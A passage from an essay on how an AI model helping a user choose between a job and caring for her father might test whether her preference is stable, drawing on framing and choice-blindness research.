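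The simplest check is to ask again with the order and wording changed. The assistant might first ask whether she wants to take the post or stay with her father, and later whether she wants to look after her father or leave his care to others. If her answer changes, it depended partly on how the options were described. Position can also affect simple choices. In Alós-Ferrer and Granic's experiment, moving a lottery to the right of the screen made people about 3.6 percentage points more likely to choose it.

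One repetition will rarely reveal an influence that small. A developer could look for it by randomising the order for many users, but would need about 3,000 people per order to reliably detect a shift of 3.6 points. Running the same comparison on different assistants could reveal a lean they share, like the one in the medical study, which no single user could see.

Asking Ines again over time also helps, but matching answers are weaker evidence than they seem. If she answered at random, she would give the same answer twice in a row half the time, and four times in a row one time in eight. She will also remember what she said and may want to be consistent, so the assistant learns more from answers a week apart than from answers a minute apart. For a choice like the post, the assistant should make these checks before she takes the step she can't undo.

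The assistant can also ask which way she leans before it gives advice, as in the charity experiment. If she leaned towards staying and then chose to go, it can ask what changed her mind. Learning something new, such as that monthly visits are possible, is a good explanation. If she can only repeat the assistant's phrases, it might ask someone else to argue for staying, or suggest that she talk to her brother.

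The assistant shouldn't give Ines's explanation much weight by itself, because people in the Swedish park fluently defended reversed answers. It is safer for the assistant to ask her to restate her choice before showing her its record, and to ask how confident she is, since confidence fell in the Argentine study even when people didn't notice the swap. It shouldn't test her by altering her answers, because that would deceive her and she might adopt the altered view.

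These checks don't show whether Ines has formed a new value or only stopped deliberating, since she could keep saying "go" just because she has already decided. Her next similar conflict is more informative. If she now ranks her work first, she will probably lean towards it when the university asks her to miss a family occasion. If she only picked an answer, she may be as torn about the family occasion as she was about the post, and the assistant should go on asking.

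No test on this list can show whether Ines discovered a value on Sunday or created it then, since either kind would survive a new order, another week and a later conflict. The difference doesn't affect her next decision, because her work comes first either way. It does matter for past decisions, for example if Ines asks whether she was wrong to turn down a similar post two years earlier. Her choice on Sunday is very little evidence about that, and the assistant should tell her so.
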